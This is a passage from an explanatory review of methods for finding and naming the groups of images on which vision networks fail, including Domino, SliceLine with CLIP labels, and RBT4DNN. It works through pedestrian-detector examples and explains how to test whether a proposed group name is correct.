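Johnson and colleagues tested whether people reach correct conclusions from such groups. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five types of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot, another method that clusters embeddings together with errors, each produced 20 groups, and another 20 were random samples of the network's misses.

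Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups, without knowing how the researchers had made them. For each group, a student saw 20 images, wrote down where they thought the network did badly, and marked the images that fitted their description. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by how well they matched the description, then confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on the confirmed matches was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found at least 15 matches for 136 descriptions and excluded the rest.

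| Groups shown | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

For both methods, significantly more images fitted the descriptions than for the random misses, but only Domino differed significantly from the random misses on correctness. Some individual verdicts are also uncertain, because with 15 images and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, which is large compared with the threshold of 20. Leaving out descriptions with few matches also removed the rarest groups, which might matter most for safety.

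The number of images that fitted a description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. For the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60 per cent of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61 per cent overall.

This makes sense given how the algorithms choose images. Suppose 1,000 scenes show people with umbrellas and the detector misses 20 of them, about its usual rate. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors could return exactly those 20. "People with umbrellas" would seem an excellent name for the group, because every image would show an umbrella and every one would be a miss. But the detector finds the other 980, so the makers would gain nothing by recording more scenes with umbrellas.

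The students also often disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza, and three different descriptions for 30 per cent. Earlier researchers had often named slices themselves and treated a name that fitted most of the images as evidence that the method worked. Given these results, such a name should be treated only as a hypothesis.

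### Starting from a list of words

Gannamaneni and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with a list of dimensions from an ODD, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. They use CLIP to label every pedestrian on most of these dimensions and take the remaining labels, such as occlusion, from the datasets' annotations. A search program then looks for labels, or pairs of labels, with high failure rates, so every group it finds already has a name.

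Gannamaneni and colleagues write that *HiBug* (2023) also labels images with attributes before looking for weaknesses, but uses a GPT-based model, and that *DebugAgent* (2025) adds a search for failing combinations. They chose CLIP because it needs less computing power.

Their search program, SliceLine, gives each group S in the dataset D the score

α × (e_S − e_D) / e_D − (1 − α) × (|D| − |S|) / |S|

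where e is a failure rate and the bars count images. With α = 0.95, as in their experiments, the first term rewards a high failure rate and the second penalises small groups. Suppose that the detector misses 2 per cent of 10,000 pedestrians. A group of 500 with a miss rate of 10 per cent scores 3.8 − 0.95 = 2.85. A group of 150 with a miss rate of 12 per cent scores only 4.75 − 3.28 = 1.47.

CLIP's labels are often wrong, which hides real differences. Suppose that the detector misses 10 per cent of people in dark coats and 2 per cent of the others. If only 80 per cent of the people labelled "dark coat" wear one, the measured rate for this label is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 per cent. If 90 per cent of the other labels are right, the measured rate for the rest is 2.8 per cent. To recover the true rate for dark coats, Gannamaneni and colleagues calculate

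(a × q − b × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

where a and b are the measured rates for the two labels, and p and q are the shares of each label that are right. Here this gives (8.4 × 0.9 − 2.8 × 0.2) / 0.7 = 10 per cent. To estimate p and q for street scenes, they checked 60 images by hand for each label.

The correction assumes that the detector fails as often on people CLIP labels correctly as on people it labels wrongly. This is doubtful, since a badly lit person is probably hard for both networks. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption doesn't always hold. They derived extra terms for such cases but left them out of the search because estimating them takes too much manual work.

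They first tried the method on 202,599 celebrity photographs that people had already labelled. The network they tested correctly recognised that a photograph showed a person 94 per cent of the time. The seven highest-ranked groups all involved hats, and they included the six worst groups according to the human labels. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69 per cent, while the estimate was 38 per cent before correction and 61 per cent after it. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69 per cent compared with a true rate of 51 per cent.

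They also ran Domino, Jain and colleagues' method, and a third method called Spotlight on the same data. Domino's top slice contained 64 per cent of all the errors, with captions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". Jain and colleagues' method named the hat but no second property, and Spotlight doesn't name the slices it finds. None of the three top slices overlapped much with the worst groups according to the human labels. But those groups came from a search over the same list of dimensions that Gannamaneni and colleagues used, so the comparison favours their method. They acknowledge that the other methods could find weaknesses outside the list.

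### Pedestrians in three datasets

Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the method to three networks that find pedestrians in street and railway scenes. They left out pedestrians who take up few pixels, because neither CLIP nor people can label them reliably. These are the worst groups they report.

| Dataset | Worst group | Corrected failure rate | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, street scenes | Not blurry, partly hidden | 22% | 6% |
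| Cityscapes, street scenes | Adult, dark skin | 10% | 1.5% |
| RailSem19, railway scenes | Young, dark skin | 100% | 64% |

These results would be serious if correct, but they rely on weak labels. All five top groups for BDD100k include the label "not blurry", which was right for only 48 per cent of the pedestrians given it, while "blurry" was right for 71 per cent. The correction therefore divides by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which turns a measured difference of one percentage point into more than five. It would be odd for a detector to have more trouble with sharp images than with blurred ones, so labelling errors seem a more likely explanation.

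In the results table for RailSem19, the worst group's failure rate is 46 percentage points above the average of 64 per cent. The formula must therefore have produced a rate of 110 per cent, which the researchers presumably capped at 100. This group has only 173 pedestrians and combines two unreliable labels, "young" (correct 42 per cent of the time) and "dark skin" (56 per cent).

All five of the top groups in Cityscapes include dark skin, but that label was right 55 per cent of the time. CLIP may have applied it to some people because they were standing in shadow. If so, poor light or low contrast, which were not on the list, could explain part of the apparent effect of skin colour. The network may still do worse on people with dark skin, so its makers would need to check by having people label both skin colour and lighting, then comparing failure rates for different skin colours in similar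 light.

### Generating images from a written requirement

If a group has a name, a tester can also generate new images of it. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts with requirements of the form "if a precondition holds, then the network shall do something". One example, based on Virginia's traffic law, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The precondition consists of terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 meters" and "in the same lane".

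They first label the training images with the glossary terms, using measurements, a map of the objects in the scene or a model that answers questions about images. They then fine-tune Flux, a model that generates images from text, on the images that meet a requirement's precondition, and use it to produce test images for that requirement. Nobody has to label the test images individually, because the second half of the requirement specifies what the network should do. Without fine-tuning, Flux produced driving scenes that differed from the training images, for example in the camera's vertical perspective.

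Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four kinds of image: handwritten digits, faces, simulated driving scenes and ImageNet photographs. Nineteen of the requirements covered the first three kinds. Automatic classifiers judged that 91.9 per cent of the images generated for these 19 met the requirements' preconditions, and 82.3 per cent of the driving scenes did. The tests exposed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements.

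The researchers checked 30 failed tests by hand in each of the ten cases where more than a tenth of the tests failed, and report false positive rates below 11.5 per cent. But they calculate this rate as a share of all tests, including those that passed. One requirement is that the network shall accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11 per cent of the tests failed, and all 30 failures they checked were false positives because there was a vehicle within 10 metres. The reported false positive rate is still only 11.3 per cent. After they removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image didn't meet the precondition either.

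Sometimes the problem was the wording of the requirement. The network often failed to slow down for red or yellow lights, but in the failed tests the light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding "within 25 meters" to the requirement. In the ImageNet tests, all three networks sometimes labelled an insect as a flower, for example when a moth was on a daisy. That image shows both, so the developers would have to decide whether "daisy" is a wrong answer.

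The makers of the pedestrian detector could require it to mark a person in a dark coat on an unlit road within 30 metres. The generator would vary the person's posture, the road and the background. But the generator learns from the training images, so it may do poorly on conditions that are rare in them. Also, the share of generated images on which the detector fails does not measure its failure rate on real roads.

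### Missing causes and wrong names

If the detector's failures depend only on contrast, and contrast is spread evenly over weather and time of day, a search over those two dimensions finds no failing group, and the makers could easily take this as a sign that the detector has none.

Adding clothing colour to the list would help even if nobody thinks of contrast. A search over pairs of properties could then find dark coats at night and pale coats in snow. It would still miss grey coats against concrete walls, because the background isn't on the list. A pair of listed properties can therefore capture part of a cause that isn't listed.

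Domino could find a cluster of such failures without a list if its embedding represents something related to contrast. But if several of the missed people happen to carry umbrellas, a tester might wrongly name the cluster "umbrellas". Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that developers may feel safe because the tool has found nothing more. They recommend continuing to test on accurately labelled, representative data.

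The two approaches work better together. A cluster can suggest a property missing from the list, and the makers can then label all their images for it and measure its effect. If the property makes a difference, they have refined their categories much as Cheng and Yan propose.

### Testing whether a name is right

To check a name, the makers should write it as a rule that someone else can apply, such as "a coat darker than mid-grey, on a road without street lights". They then collect new images that fit the rule, without looking at the detector's answers, and compare the detector's failure rate on these images with its rate on others. They must leave out the images that suggested the name, since the algorithm chose those partly because the detector failed on them.

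The name given to a failing group can also be partly right. Suppose, as before, that 5 per cent of scenes have low contrast and that nine in ten of these occur at night. The detector again misses 30 per cent of the people in low-contrast scenes and 0.5 per cent in the rest. Suppose also that half of all scenes occur at night and that 30 per cent of pedestrians wear dark coats, both by day and by night. All the low-contrast scenes at night involve a dark coat, and all those by day involve a grey one. One pedestrian in ten carries an umbrella, whatever the contrast.

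| Proposed name | Share of scenes | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 10% | 2.0% | 10% |
| Night | 50% | 3.2% | 80% |
| Dark coat | 30% | 4.9% | 75% |
| Dark coat at night | 15% | 9.4% | 71% |
| Low contrast | 5% | 30% | 76% |

"Umbrella" fails the check because its failure rate is the same as the average. The other four names pass, but they aren't equally useful. "Night" covers most of the failures, yet a team that recorded 100 night scenes would get only about three that the detector fails on. "Low contrast" covers nearly as many failures in a tenth of the scenes. The makers should look at both the failure rate and the share of failures that a name covers. They could easily stop at "dark coat at night", which is true and fairly useful but leaves out grey coats by day.

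The number of new images matters as well. With 100 images of dark coats at night, the makers can expect about nine misses, compared with two in 100 ordinary scenes, so they would usually notice the difference. With 15 images, they can expect only one or two misses, which is weak evidence of a difference.

Jain and colleagues checked their group names using the real test images closest to each caption in CLIP's space and images they generated along the direction itself. For cats, the hard caption was a white cat on grass and the easy one a cat indoors. On average over the classes, the tested network did worse on the hard images than on the easy ones, whether real or generated. This supports the names, but the researchers had also used CLIP to find the direction, choose the caption and select the real images. If CLIP confuses white cats with overexposed photographs, the same mistake could affect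 all three steps. Johnson and colleagues reduced this risk by having people confirm each match.

Even a large difference in failure rates doesn't show that the named property causes the failures. To test this, the makers can photograph the same person in the same place, first in a dark coat and then in a pale one. If the detector misses only the dark coat on an unlit road and only the pale coat in snow, neither colour alone explains the failures, and someone may then think of contrast with the background. An image generator can make such pairs more easily, though a person has to check that nothing else has changed. Some failures may depend on patterns too faint for people to see, as in the adversarial examples of Ilyas and colleagues, and the makers may never find a rule for those failures that a person could apply.
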